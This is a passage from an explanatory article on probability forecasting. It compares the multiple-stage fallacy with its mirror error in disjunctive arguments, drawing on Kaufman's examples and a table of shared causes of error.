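Kaufman argues that someone estimating a large, uncertain thing has little to go on, and that working through the steps helps avoid the planning fallacy. He points out that businesses routinely multiply the rates at each step to estimate how many people will buy something. If 20% of a site's visitors look at a product, 30% of those put it in their basket and 50% of those pay, 3% of visitors buy it. Kaufman says such estimates do much better than guessing the final rate.

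That example is weaker support for forecasts of AI risk than it looks. A shop can count how many of the people who put a product in their basket went on to pay, but forecasters can't observe worlds in which AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, so they have to imagine them. Kaufman noted that the argument so far rested on very few cases, and asked readers for others in which the method had succeeded or failed.

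His own experience shows that unpacking can distort a chain even when the author wants it to succeed. In his first version, the catch-all categories of failure added up to a 75% chance that cryonics would fail for "other reasons", which he later corrected. He says he was not a motivated skeptic, since he had hoped cryonics would work and, before building the model, had chosen the probability at which he would sign up.

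### Which causes the two errors share

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the overestimate that comes from listing many routes to an outcome as the mirror image of the multiple-stage fallacy. Slightly overestimating the probability of each of many exclusive routes makes their sum far too high, just as slightly underestimating the probability of each of many required steps makes their product far too low. The comparison holds for some causes of error but not for others.

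| Cause | Effect on a route list | Effect on a stagewise product | Mirror image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates move towards the middle | Raises it, if the routes are unlikely | Lowers it if the steps are likely, but raises it if they are unlikely | Partly |
| The author adds more entries than needed | Raises it | Lowers it | Yes |
| The author treats related events as unrelated | Raises it, if the routes tend to occur together | Lowers it, if the steps tend to occur together | Yes |
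| Packed descriptions lose support | Raises it, because each route competes with a packed "anything else" | Lowers it, if "the chain continues" loses more than its alternative | Partly |
| The author forgets a route | Lowers it | Lowers it | No |
| A vivid story makes an event seem likely | Raises it, because each route has its own story | Raises a judgment of the whole chain, which multiplying can correct | No |

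Related events affect both methods because a common cause, such as weak governments, makes routes overlap and makes each step evidence for the next.

Forgetting a route to the outcome lowers both the list estimate and the chain estimate, so the two methods can err in the same direction. An author who has both estimates therefore cannot assume that the truth lies between them.

The errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. The post argues that people rarely add up a long list of routes, and more often call the case for something "disjunctive" and leave the overestimate implicit. Chains usually come with numbers, so a critic can challenge each one. But a sum of probabilities can exceed 100%, while a product can't, however wrong its steps are. In the example with seven equal outcomes, a person who judged each of the six escapes separately would give each one 19%, for an impossible total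 of 115%. The same person's chain gave the catastrophe 9%, and a reader couldn't tell from that number alone that it should have been 14%.
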